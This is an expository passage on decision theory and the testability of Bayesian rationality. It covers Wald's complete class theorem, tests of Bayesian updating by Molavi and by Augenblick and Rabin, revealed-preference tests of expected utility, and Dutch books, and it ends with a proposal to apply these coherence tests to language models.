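In the example, the rules that are best under some prior are exactly the rules that no other rule dominates. Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that this nearly holds in general. If there are finitely many states, signals and acts, the likelihoods are known, and losses are finite, then every undominated rule minimizes expected loss under some prior. Conversely, any rule that minimizes expected loss under a prior that gives every state positive probability is undominated. Statisticians call this the complete class theorem because every rule outside the class of Bayesian rules is dominated by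 one inside it.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a proof that one can follow on a graph.

1. Plot each rule as a point, with its average loss if the patient is ill on one axis and its average loss if the patient is healthy on the other. (More states need more axes.) A doctor may also toss a weighted coin to choose between two rules, and the result lies on the straight line between their points. The points that doctors can reach therefore form a convex set, one without dents or holes.
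2. Add every point that is at least as bad in both states as some point in the set. An undominated rule lies on the edge of this larger set. If it were inside, we could move a little towards lower losses in both states at once and still find a rule at least that good.
3. Through any edge point of a closed convex set we can draw a straight line, or in more dimensions a hyperplane, that leaves the whole set on one side. The line's equation gives one weight for each state, and no available rule has a lower weighted sum of losses than the rule we started from.
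4. None of the weights is negative. If one were, raising the loss in that state would lower the weighted sum, yet the worse point is also in the larger set.
5. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. They are now a prior, and the rule minimizes expected loss under it.

For the rule of treating on a high reading, one such line has weights of 0.75 on illness and 0.25 on health. The rule's weighted loss is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525, which is lower than that of every other rule in the table.

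The first step needs the coin tosses, because an agent who can't randomize can be undominated without being Bayesian. Demski (2018) gives an example in *Complete Class* with two possible worlds and three acts. The first act is worth 2 in either world, the second is worth 1 in one world and 10 in the other, and the third is worth 10 and 1. Neither of the other two acts dominates the first, but no prior favours the first, since one of the others always has an expected value of at least 5.5. Tossing a fair coin between those two is worth 5.5 in both worlds, which does dominate the first act.

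The theorem also assumes known likelihoods, which Demski finds strange in an argument meant to show that agents should have probabilities at all. He proposes building the signal into the state. The doctor would then face six states, such as "ill with a low reading" and "healthy with a high reading", instead of just ill and healthy. Each state determines the reading, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. Demski calls this an easy modification that loses no expressive power.

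But it removes the constraint. With six states, no rule dominates the middle-only rule any more, because a doctor who starts treating on high readings does worse in the state "healthy with a high reading". All eight dispositions are now undominated, and each is best under some prior over the six states. Dale's jurors were already in this position, because Dale's possible worlds are pairs of a transcript and a fact about guilt. The theorem rules out behaviour only to the extent that something other than the agent's prior determines how states produce signals.

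### When there are infinitely many states

Even with only two states, the undominated rules are not quite the same as the Bayesian ones when there is a continuum of acts. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster gives a probability p of heads, losing p² if it lands tails and (1 − p)² if it lands heads. Always forecasting 0 is undominated, because any other forecast does worse with the two-tailed coin, but only a forecaster who is certain of tails would choose it. A Bayesian rule can also be dominated if the prior gives some state zero probability, because, as Polson and Zantedeschi point out, improving the rule in that state doesn't change its expected loss. For example, a doctor who is sure that a patient is healthy has no reason to prefer the more effective of two drugs that are harmless to healthy people, and so may choose the less effective one, which is dominated.

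With infinitely many states, some undominated rules aren't best under any prior. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity that could be any real number, the measurement error is normally distributed with variance 1, and the loss is the square of the mistake in the scientist's report. Reporting the measurement unchanged is undominated. A Bayesian whose prior is normal with mean zero and variance v would instead report v/(1 + v) times the measurement. That fraction approaches 1 as v grows but never reaches it, so reporting the measurement unchanged is a limit of Bayesian rules. It isn't the best rule under any prior with total probability 1.

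Versions of the theorem for infinite cases therefore either add conditions or weaken the conclusion. Wald assumed that the set of states was compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that he also needed a strong form of continuity. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version for compact sets of states in which each rule's average loss varies continuously with the state. Without such conditions, the usual result is that undominated rules are Bayesian or limits of Bayesian rules. However, a limit of Bayesian rules can itself be dominated. The statistician Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that this is true of reporting the bare measurements when someone measures three or more quantities at once.

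Another way to recover the match is to let priors include infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) characterizes undominated rules as those that are Bayesian once such weights are allowed. But allowing them makes the prior look even less like a description of anyone's opinions.

### A different prior for each decision

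Even in the finite case, the proof starts with a rule and works back to a prior. A doctor who treats patients with high readings because the hospital's handbook says to may never have thought about how common the illness is, yet the rule fits every prior from 0.6 to 0.9. If we don't know how harmful each kind of mistake is, we can't narrow down the prior even that far, because a higher prior has the same effect on the cutoff as greater harm from leaving the ill untreated.

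Minimax choosers are a harder case for anyone who treats these priors as beliefs. A minimax chooser picks the rule with the lowest average loss in the worst state, without using a prior. In the example, a minimax doctor gives the drug after a random two-thirds of high readings and never otherwise. The average loss is 0.6 whether the patient is ill or healthy. This rule is undominated, and it is optimal only under a prior that gives illness a probability of 0.6.

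Suppose the doctor must also decide whether to isolate the same patient. The loss is 1 for isolating a healthy patient and 9 for failing to isolate an ill one. The minimax rule is to isolate after every middle or high reading and after a third of the low ones. Its average loss is again 0.6 in both states, but the only prior probability of illness that fits this rule is 0.4. The doctor's isolation policy therefore implies that the patient is probably healthy, even though the drug policy implies that the same patient is probably ill.

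The probability comes from the losses. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) sketches a proof of the complete class theorem that treats a decision problem as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategies are random mixtures. An opponent who chose the patient's condition to hurt the doctor would do best by making illness 60% likely in the drug decision and 40% likely in the isolation decision, but the doctor needn't believe either figure.

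Together, the two minimax rules have an average loss of 1.2 whichever condition the patient has. A doctor who ignored the test, withheld the drug from everyone and isolated everyone would lose exactly 1. So two rules that are each undominated can be dominated when combined. A minimax chooser can avoid this by treating both decisions as one problem, for which the worst-case loss is 1 and a prior of 0.5 fits, but this requires knowing in advance which decisions will come up together. Polson and Zantedeschi observe a similar problem in learning, where a forecaster's rule for each sample size may be undominated under a different prior, so that no single prior fits the whole sequence.

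### Is domination a reason to be Bayesian?

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions in each state the world might be in, without assigning probabilities to the states. Wald's theorem is awkward for them because it relies on domination, which is a frequentist standard. *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)* presents the theorem as a result that might persuade a frequentist to prefer Bayesian methods to confidence intervals.

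Demski regards Wald's argument as the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. Dutch books and money pumps are hypothetical games in which the agent loses to an exploiter, and a person can reply that they won't play. Wald's argument concerns the decision the agent actually faces, and helps the agent by showing that another rule does at least as well in every state.

Checking for dominance can catch natural-looking mistakes. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that a coin lands heads by the fraction of heads so far, and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. After three heads in three tosses, they give tails no chance, so the penalty is infinite if tails comes up. Polson and Zantedeschi explain that adding half a head and half a tail to the count dominates this method. The corrected forecast for heads is 3.5/4, or 0.875, and it comes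 from a standard Bayesian prior.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay against the view that reasoning is good only insofar as it approximates an ideal Bayesian's, also calls the theorem the best argument Bayesians have. It adds that frequentists already accept the benefit, since they can use Bayesian methods whenever those perform well. But it denies that the prior must represent anyone's information. A statistician can choose a prior because it limits the worst case, or because the resulting intervals contain the truth at the stated rate. Being undominated is also a weak requirement, since in many problems giving the same estimate regardless of the data is undominated.

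In the doctor's table, for example, treating everyone is undominated, while treating only on the middle reading is dominated. But if 70% of the patients are ill, treating everyone has an average loss of 2.7, compared with 1.3 for the middle-only rule. A doctor told to replace the dominated rule with a Bayesian one could therefore more than double the average loss by choosing the wrong prior. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, here treating on high readings, but the doctor has to find it by other means.

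The theorem gives no reason to have credences, as its critics say, but it does give an agent with known likelihoods and finitely many options a reason to behave as if it had them. When several decisions depend on the same unknown fact, the theorem also gives the agent a reason to behave as if the same credence guided them all, which is more than the critics usually grant.

### Dale's argument against objective likelihood ratios

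If known likelihoods constrain a doctor, they should also constrain a juror, as long as someone can supply them. Dale argues that nobody can prescribe one likelihood ratio to all jurors. Dale's reason is that a juror whose prior probability for a hypothesis is x can't assign any evidence a likelihood ratio above 1/x, so any value the law chose would contradict many jurors' beliefs.

The bound of 1/x holds for the probability of the evidence given guilt divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The overall probability is at least x times the probability given guilt, because it includes the cases in which the defendant is guilty and the evidence appears. Posner instead divides by the probability of the evidence given innocence, and that ratio has no upper limit.

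We can check this with the bystander's testimony about the shooting, which Dale quotes just before making the argument. The prior odds are 1 to 2, so x is 1/3 and the supposed limit is 3, but Posner's ratio is 8. The overall probability of the testimony is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3, so Dale's quantity is 0.8 ÷ 1/3 = 2.4. Both give a credence of 0.8, since 2.4 × 1/3 = 0.8 and multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives odds of 4 to 1. If the probability of a false accusation were 0.001 instead of 0.1, Posner's ratio would be 800, while Dale's quantity would still be just under 3.

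So a court could tell every juror to use a ratio of 8 for this testimony without contradicting any prior strictly between 0 and 1. The jurors would then agree on how strong the evidence is, even if they reached different conclusions.

Dale argues more convincingly that a ratio is part of a juror's whole system of beliefs, and that the probability axioms don't determine it. Posner counts evidence as relevant when its ratio differs from 1. Dale replies that if new testimony is logically independent of everything before it, some priors make it relevant and others make it irrelevant. The ratio must therefore come from another source. A laboratory can supply one for a blood test, but nobody has watched thousands of bystanders testify about shootings where the facts were already known, and Posner made up the 0.8 and the 0.1.

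However, a court wouldn't need exact figures to exclude the two-witness juror. That juror convicts when two witnesses each give the defendant an alibi, and acquits when one witness accuses the defendant and nobody else testifies. If the juror accepts only that the lone accusation has a higher likelihood ratio than the pair of alibis, no combination of prior and fixed threshold can produce both verdicts.

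## Choices and beliefs recorded as evidence arrives

Nobody publishes likelihoods for witnesses as a laboratory does for a blood test, but an observer can learn more about a juror by asking for verdicts while the trial is still going on. Suppose the two witnesses take their turns in a fixed order. The first has just testified, and the second may either testify or stay silent. The two-witness juror, with a threshold of 0.9 and the prior used earlier, will end at 0.9 if the second witness testifies and at 0.1 otherwise. At this point the juror thinks the second witness is three times as likely to testify as to stay silent, so the credence in guilt is

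0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and a juror who had to give a final verdict now would acquit.

The averaging constraint that ties a juror's prior to the possible final credences also applies at every stage of the trial. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers averaged, so a juror who would convict whether or not the second witness testifies must already have a credence at or above the threshold, and must convict now. This constraint is testable and holds for any prior and threshold. It is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose the same way whether or not something is true, you should choose that way without knowing.

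An observer could ask for a verdict before the trial, after the first witness's turn and after the second's. There are one, two and four possible situations at those points, seven in all, so there are 128 ways to assign verdicts to them. Only 54 satisfy the constraint. When the observer saw only final verdicts and could attribute any prior to the juror, all sixteen dispositions were rationalizable.

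The constraint assumes that the value of a verdict depends on whether the defendant is guilty and not on when the juror gives it. A juror who thinks it unfair to convict anyone before hearing every witness may acquit at the halfway point despite being sure to convict at the end. This reason is sensible, but if we let utilities depend on the stage of the trial, we can again rationalize every pattern of verdicts.

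### Plans for every state of the evidence

Borhani and Green (2016), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, build a general theory on this idea. They start with alternatives, such as carrying an umbrella or staying at home, and evidential states, which are concrete records such as a list of test results. They leave out the states of the world and outcomes that usually define a decision problem, because they think a theory meant to explain observable choices shouldn't start from things that exist only in the agent's mind. One evidential state is more specific than another if it contains more data. A plan specifies which alternative the agent would choose in each evidential state.

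Their consistency condition generalizes the constraint on the juror. If the agent would choose the same alternative whatever the next piece of evidence turned out to be, it must choose that alternative before seeing that evidence.

The condition works best when evidence comes from a fixed schedule of experiments. Each experiment must have at least two possible results, exactly one of which occurs. Borhani and Green prove that a plan for such a schedule satisfies the condition if and only if, for some probabilities and utilities, it always picks the alternative with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far.

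Half of the proof is the averaging argument again, since an alternative that is best after every possible result is also best beforehand. The other half constructs the probabilities and utilities from the plan:

1. Take an evidential state in which the agent doesn't choose some alternative a. By the condition, at least one possible next result must also lead to a choice other than a, and so on after that. So there is a whole course of future evidence along which the agent never chooses a.
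2. Make a possible world out of that course of evidence. In that world, give an alternative a utility of 1 if the agent chooses it at any point from the original state onwards, and 0 otherwise. The agent's choice in the original state gets 1 and a gets 0.
3. Do this for every evidential state and every alternative the agent rejects there. List the worlds so that those built for earlier states come first, and make each world a third as probable as the one before it. Each world then outweighs all the later ones put together, so in every evidential state the agent's choice comes out ahead.

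These worlds are clearly not the agent's opinions. As with Dale's juror, the construction works backwards from the behaviour, and Borhani and Green point out that other probabilities would fit too. For an agent watching coin tosses, a natural prior would give equal probability to sequences of heads and tails that differ only in order, but their proof produces one that puts all its weight on a list of particular sequences.

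### Evidence that doesn't come from an experiment

If pieces of evidence can overlap, a Bayes rational agent may break the condition. In a version of one of Borhani and Green's examples, one of five equally likely suspects took some money. Three are men, Adam, Ben and Carl, and two are women. The agent has to bet on whether a man or a woman did it. If it learns that the culprit is either Adam or one of the women, the probability that a woman did it becomes 2/3, so it bets on a woman. The same happens with Ben or Carl in Adam's place. These three pieces of evidence cover every possibility, and the agent would bet on a woman after learning any one of them. But with no evidence, the probability that a man did it is 3/5, so the agent should bet on a man.

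Averaging fails here because the women appear in all three pieces of evidence. If a detective had to announce exactly one of the three, the announcement would be a proper experiment, and the puzzle would disappear. When a woman is guilty, all three announcements are true. If the detective then picks one at random, hearing "Adam or one of the women" leaves the probability that a woman is guilty at 2/5, and the agent keeps betting on a man.

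The condition can also be too weak. Suppose that exactly one of three possibilities is true and that an agent has this plan for choosing among a, b and c:

| Evidence | Choice |
|---|---|
| None | a |
| It is 1 or 3 | b |
| It is 2 or 3 | c |
| It is 1 | c |
| It is 2 | b |
| It is 3 | a |

The agent never makes the same choice after every possible next piece of evidence, so it can't violate the condition. But it prefers b to c after learning that the truth is 1 or 3, and also after learning that it is 2. These cases cover every possibility, so b must have a higher expected utility than c overall. The agent also prefers c to b after learning that the truth is 2 or 3, and after learning that it is 1, so c must have a higher expected utility than b overall. No probabilities and utilities can satisfy both requirements.

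To use the condition, an observer therefore has to know both what the agent learned and what else it might have learned. This is why the order of the witnesses mattered. If a court's record listed who had spoken but not in what order, "the first witness has spoken" and "the second witness has spoken" would overlap, because both can be true.

### A single history

The observer also has to know what the agent would have done after evidence that never arrived. Ordinary records of behaviour show only what the agent did after the evidence that did arrive, which is one path through the plan.

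Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proves that no record of choices and events can refute the hypothesis that an agent maximizes expected utility if the observer knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its payoffs. In his example, the observer notes each day whether someone carries an umbrella and whether it rains. We can assign this person a utility of 1 for having an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in the sun, and 0 otherwise, and a credence in rain of 3/4 on days they carried the umbrella and 1/4 on other days. Each choice then maximizes expected utility. These credences all come from one prior over endless sequences of wet and dry days, under which each day has its own chance of rain and past weather is no guide to it. Someone who has carried an umbrella on every sunny day for years, and never on a wet one, has been very unlucky but has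 broken no rule of Bayesian updating.

Zambrano then asks what else we would need to know to make the hypothesis testable. Knowing that the agent regards the order of wet and dry days as irrelevant isn't enough, because the agent might be certain from the start that the chance of rain is the same every day, and have utilities that make the two acts equally good at that chance. The walker from the first umbrella example would be in this position if they were certain that the chance of rain was always 0.3, and could then take or leave the umbrella in any pattern.

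The result fails if the observer also knows that the agent's prior over the chance of rain covers every value from 0 to 1. The agent's credence in rain must then approach the actual frequency of rain, so some sequences of choices no longer fit any utilities, unless the utilities vary with the unknown chance.

### When everyone becomes more confident

Zambrano's construction attributes whatever credences it needs, so asking people for their credences should help. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, works out how much. An analyst asks a large group of people for their credences about some fact, then asks again after each has privately received a signal. The analyst observes all the credences perfectly. The people start with the same prior and respond to signals in the same way, and their signals are independent draws from the same source. All these conditions make violations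 of Bayes' rule easier to detect. The only thing the analyst doesn't know is how likely the people thought each signal was.

Molavi proves that the answers are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event, the group's average posterior (the credence someone has after the signal) is at most c times the prior. When there are only finitely many possibilities, this means only that the group doesn't give any probability after the signal to something it had ruled out, so if the prior rules nothing out, any set of posteriors is consistent with Bayesian updating.

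In Molavi's example, everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 that the state is H and not L. A quarter of the people then move up to 0.8, and the rest become certain of H. This appears to violate the averaging constraint, since 0.5 can't be an average of 0.8 and 1. But the constraint concerns the credences that people thought they might end up with, and they may have thought that a third signal was possible. Molavi gives these subjective probabilities:

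| | Signal that leads to 0.8 | Signal that leads to certainty | Signal that never occurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State is H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State is L | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

After the first signal, the credence in H is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. After the second signal, it is 1. The third signal, which nobody received, would have made people certain of L. They gave it a probability of almost 44%. The average of 0.8, 1 and 0, weighted by the probability of each signal, is 0.5, which matches the prior credence in H, as it should.

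The constant c comes from a general construction. We divide the true frequency of each observed signal by c and split the result between the states in the proportions that the posterior requires. This leaves each state with a remainder, equal to its prior minus 1/c times its average posterior, which we assign to the signal that never occurs. The construction works as long as no remainder is negative, which is the condition in the theorem. In the example, the average posterior for H is 0.95 and the prior is 0.5, so any c of at least 1.9 works.

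Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating looks the same from outside as Bayesian updating by people with mistaken beliefs about the signals. The mistake in the example is very large, as if a thousand people had each expected a signal with a probability of 44% and none had received it. But being mistaken doesn't make an expectation incoherent, and Bayes rationality requires only coherence.

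### Limits on what people expected

The observer must assume something about people's expectations to exclude the signal that never occurs. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, study this problem in laboratory experiments, where subjects may have their own theories about what the experimenter is doing. They find that "anything goes" without limits on those theories, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. They propose designing experiments to limit what subjects can suppose, for example by generating the information during the experiment. A subject who watches the experimenter draw a ball from an urn of red and blue balls has little reason to expect a green one.

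Suppose people consider possible exactly the signals that occur, but may be wrong about how often each one occurs. According to Molavi's restatement of Shmaya and Yariv's result, the prior must then be a weighted average of the observed posteriors, with every weight above zero. Under the stronger assumption that people expect each signal as often as it occurs, the prior must equal the actual average posterior. The table applies the three standards to a group whose members all start with a prior of 0.5.

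| What people expected | A quarter end at 0.8, the rest at 1 | A quarter end at 0.3, the rest at 0.9 | Half end at 0.2, half at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signals that occur, and perhaps others | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only the signals that occur | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Each signal as often as it occurs | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |

In the middle case the average posterior is 0.75. People who started at 0.5 must have thought the discouraging signal had a probability of 2/3, but only a quarter of them received it.

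Economists often treat equality between the prior and the average posterior as the mark of a Bayesian. This condition is easy to misapply, because a group can fail it while knowing exactly how likely each signal is in each state. Suppose many doctors each run the medical test with low, middle and high readings once on the same patient, who is ill. They all start at 0.5 and know the published figures. A high reading takes a doctor to 6/7, a middle one leaves them at 1/2, and a low one takes them to 1/7. Since the patient is ill, 60% of the readings are high and only 10% are low, so the average posterior is about 0.68. The doctors have made no mistake. The average rose because evidence tends to lead people towards the truth, and it would have fallen to 0.32 if the patient had been healthy. To use the equality as a test, an observer needs many separate questions and has to assume that the prior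 matches how often the answer is yes.

Philosophers have also arrived at the weighted-average condition in another way. In *Updating Probability*, van Fraassen and Halpern (2016) consider agents whose credences change even though they haven't learned any proposition they could state. They prove that the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors the agent might adopt, with every weight above zero, exactly when the change could be the visible part of a better-informed agent's conditionalization. Their example is the United States Senate of 1994, which had 44 Republicans and 56 Democrats. If all seven women, two of them Republicans, leave office, an agent who keeps track of senators' sex conditionalizes on the news. Another agent, who has never distinguished men from women, changes the probability that a senator is a Republican from 44/100 to 42/93. The change looks abrupt to an onlooker,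 but it matches the first agent's credences. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends an older theorem of the same kind. It shows that an agent's possible posteriors can come from conditionalization if and only if they fit the prior according to a general form of the reflection principle, which ties present credences to the ones the agent might come to have.

These results don't conflict with Molavi's, because van Fraassen and Halpern consider every posterior that the agent's way of updating allows, while Molavi's analyst sees only the posteriors that people actually reach. Their example also shows that describing an agent as conditionalizing implies little about its psychology. The second agent's credences change as if it had conditionalized on the women's departure, although it has no credence about women senators.

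### Forecasters who change their minds too much

Economists have long argued that people don't update as Bayesians do. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) cites a large body of evidence for this and proposes that people depart from Bayes' rule because they have several priors at once. Many tests of Bayesian updating require the researcher to know what the evidence meant, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that uses only people's credences.

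They compare two quantities. The movement of someone's credence is the sum of the squares of its changes. The uncertainty of a credence π is π(1 − π), which is greatest at 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, suppose the credence changes from π to π′. A little algebra shows that the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

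(2π − 1)(π − π′)

On average π′ equals π, by the averaging constraint, so this difference is zero on average.

They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the credence that both land heads. It starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case has probability 1/2, so expected movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

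There is therefore reason to doubt that someone who changes their mind a great deal without becoming more certain is Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Eleven swings between 0.25 and 0.75 would exceed that. Zambrano's kind of argument still applies, since a Bayesian could go through those swings by chance, but this would be very unlikely.

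The main data come from a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its organizers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and asked them for probabilities of geopolitical events. The volunteers chose their questions and could revise their answers at any time. The organizers encouraged revisions and paid for participation, not accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 reports by 3,408 forecasters on 291 events, and added a final credence of 0 or 1 once the outcome was known. On average the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of the forecasters showed some excess movement.

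The excess also seems to be a stable trait. Among people who made more reports than average, its correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Careless reporting could also produce excess movement, but the random errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for credences near 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin think is implausibly large. In their models, excess movement results from overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to one's earlier beliefs.

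Augenblick and Rabin applied the same test to two sources that aren't individual people. The website FanGraphs estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game from the results of similar situations in past games. Its estimates moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much over 286,257 sporting events, and the excess fell to 1.2% without the smallest trades.

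All these figures depend on the prior matching the objective probability of the event. If it doesn't, people who update perfectly can fail the test. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to events that happen 12.25% of the time, and makes no further report before learning the outcome. The expected movement is 0.1225 × 0.9² + 0.8775 × 0.1² = 0.108, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. The slightly mistaken prior produces the entire 20% excess. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 0.6 when they should have started at 0.5, and found that the test hardly ever flagged them. But the test is weakest near 0.5, because the factor 2π − 1 is close to zero there. The forecasters' record is good evidence that something was wrong with their credences, but weaker evidence that they updated wrongly, and a mistaken prior does not violate Bayes rationality.

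Because of the same weakness, Molavi's group passes Augenblick and Rabin's test perfectly, even though its average credence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Everyone in the group starts at exactly 0.5. Moving to 0.8 gives a movement of 0.09 and reduces uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. Moving to 1 gives 0.25 for both.

An observer can ask people what they expect instead of assuming that their expectations are accurate. Molavi mentions later work by the economists Bohren and Hauser in which the analyst also sees people's forecasts of their own future beliefs. Members of Molavi's group would pass if they had predicted a 44% chance of ending up certain of L. A person whose belief is 0.5 now and who predicts that the next signal will move it to either 0.8 or 1 has violated the averaging constraint before any signal arrives.

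## Investors and language models choosing at varied odds

An observer can vary the stakes of people's choices instead of relying on what they say they expect. Suppose a juror who has heard all the evidence is asked whether they would convict the defendant, which requires a credence in guilt of at least 0.9, and whether they would find the defendant liable if the victim sued over the same act, which requires only 0.5. A credence of at least 0.9 is also at least 0.5, so a juror who convicts must also find liability, whatever prior they started with.

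With two possible witnesses there are four transcripts. Each transcript gets two verdicts, which can be paired in four ways, so there are 256 ways to assign verdicts to all four transcripts. The rule excludes one of the four pairs for every transcript, which leaves 81 assignments. All 81 fit some prior, because we can give each transcript whatever credence in guilt its verdicts require.

This test only works if we know which threshold is higher, and thresholds depend on the juror's utilities. A juror who thinks it worse to take an innocent person's money than their liberty might convict and then find no liability. With a bet, the observer sets the threshold by choosing the price. Suppose we offer someone a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at each price from 10 to 90 cents in steps of ten. Anyone who prefers more money to less and buys at one price must also buy at every lower price, so only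 10 of the 512 possible patterns of buying and refusing remain. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the buyer, we can also infer their credence in rain to within ten percentage points from the highest price they accept.

### Holding more of the ticket that costs twice as much

The value of an extra dollar usually depends on how many dollars someone already has, so a better test wouldn't assume a particular utility for money. Investors provide data for such a test when they divide a budget between assets that pay off in different circumstances. Suppose a rain ticket pays $3 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays $3 if it doesn't. A buyer gets two offers of these tickets for the same day, with $30 to spend each time.

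| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | $2 | $1 | 12 | 6 |
| Second offer | $1 | $2 | 6 | 12 |

In each case the buyer holds more of the ticket that costs twice as much. Under the first offer, they could have traded one rain ticket for two more dry tickets. They already stood to receive less money in dry weather than in wet, so if extra money matters less the more one has, each additional dry ticket would have been worth at least as much in dry weather as the lost rain ticket was in wet. Refusing that trade makes sense only if rain is at least twice as probable as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as probable as rain, and no credence in rain satisfies both conditions.

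The economists Echenique and Saito proved in 2015 that a condition of this kind captures everything that expected utility maximization implies about such purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives a version of the condition that uses lists of comparisons, each between a larger holding and a smaller one. A list is balanced if every state and every offer appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side. For each comparison, we divide the price of the ticket in the larger holding by the price of the ticket in the smaller one. The condition is that the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every balanced list.

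In the example, the first comparison is 12 rain tickets against 6 dry tickets under the first offer. The second is 12 dry tickets against 6 rain tickets under the second offer. Each state and each offer appears once on each side. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the purchases violate the condition.

To see why a Bayes rational buyer satisfies it, suppose the buyer's utility for money is smooth and they hold some of every ticket. They then buy each kind of ticket up to the point where

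price = probability of the state × value of an extra dollar in that state ÷ value of an extra dollar of budget

The units are chosen so that a ticket pays one dollar. When we multiply the ratios for a balanced list, the probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the values of extra budget cancel because the offers balance. This leaves only the values of an extra dollar in each state, which are never higher for a larger holding than for a smaller one, so the product can't exceed 1. Echenique and Saito also proved the harder converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies the condition, there are positive probabilities for the states and a utility function for money under which every purchase was the best available. A computer can check the condition by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

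The theorem allows any prior, as Dale's did for jurors, but it restricts utility in two ways. A dollar must be worth the same in wet weather as in dry, and each extra dollar must be worth no more than the last. A farmer who needs money most in a drought, or someone who enjoys risk, could fail the test without making a mistake. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also proved a version in which utility may depend on the state.

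### Utility without credences

A weaker test, due to the economist Sydney Afriat, checks only whether purchases maximize some utility function over baskets of goods. Buying one basket when another was affordable reveals that the buyer likes the first at least as much as the second. By Afriat's theorem, purchases fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy this axiom: if a chain of such choices ranks basket x at least as high as basket y, the buyer never bought y when x was cheaper.

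The purchases in the table also fail this test. Under each offer, the buyer could have bought the basket chosen under the other offer for $24 and had $6 left, but chose the more expensive basket.

Now suppose the buyer has $5 for the first offer and buys two rain tickets and one dry one, then has $50 for the second and buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. At the first prices the second basket would have cost $40, which the buyer couldn't afford, so the first purchase doesn't contradict the second, and together they pass Afriat's test. But the product of price ratios is still 4. The buyer's preferences among baskets of tickets are orderly, but no credence in rain could explain them unless money is worth more in one kind of weather. Echenique (2019) reports in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that the older research concerned utility maximization in general, and that economists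 have more recently worked out what specific theories such as expected utility imply for data like these.

### De Finetti's theorem as a test

An observer can also ask an agent for its credences, rather than infer them from purchases, and treat the answers as prices for bets. De Finetti proved that stated credences in a finite list of events fit some probability function if and only if no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose the agent money. Later writers dispute whether a sure loss shows irrationality.

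Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. An opponent sells them half of a $1 ticket on A for 30 cents and half of a $1 ticket on not-A for 25 cents. Exactly one of the two pays, so the opponent takes in 55 cents and hands back 50. The total staked is one unit, counting each half ticket as half a unit, so the sure loss is 0.05 per unit staked. For n events, the largest sure loss is

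max over stakes b, of the min over outcomes, of b₁(X₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Xₙ − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the stated credence in the i-th event, Xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A negative stake is a bet against the event. This is also a linear program.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that this number is also the smallest amount such that the credences can all be made coherent without moving any of them by more than that amount. In the example, 0.6 and 0.5 become coherent if each falls by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. They also point out that coherent credences can be inaccurate. Someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

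### Andrews's proposal

Andrews, an economist at MIT, wants to apply all three theorems to language models. A researcher would generate betting or budget problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a score that is zero when the answers pass the theorem's test. The researcher could report that score or use it as a penalty in training. This wouldn't require knowing the right answers or waiting to see which events happened, and a model can answer thousands of questions, which would exhaust a human subject.

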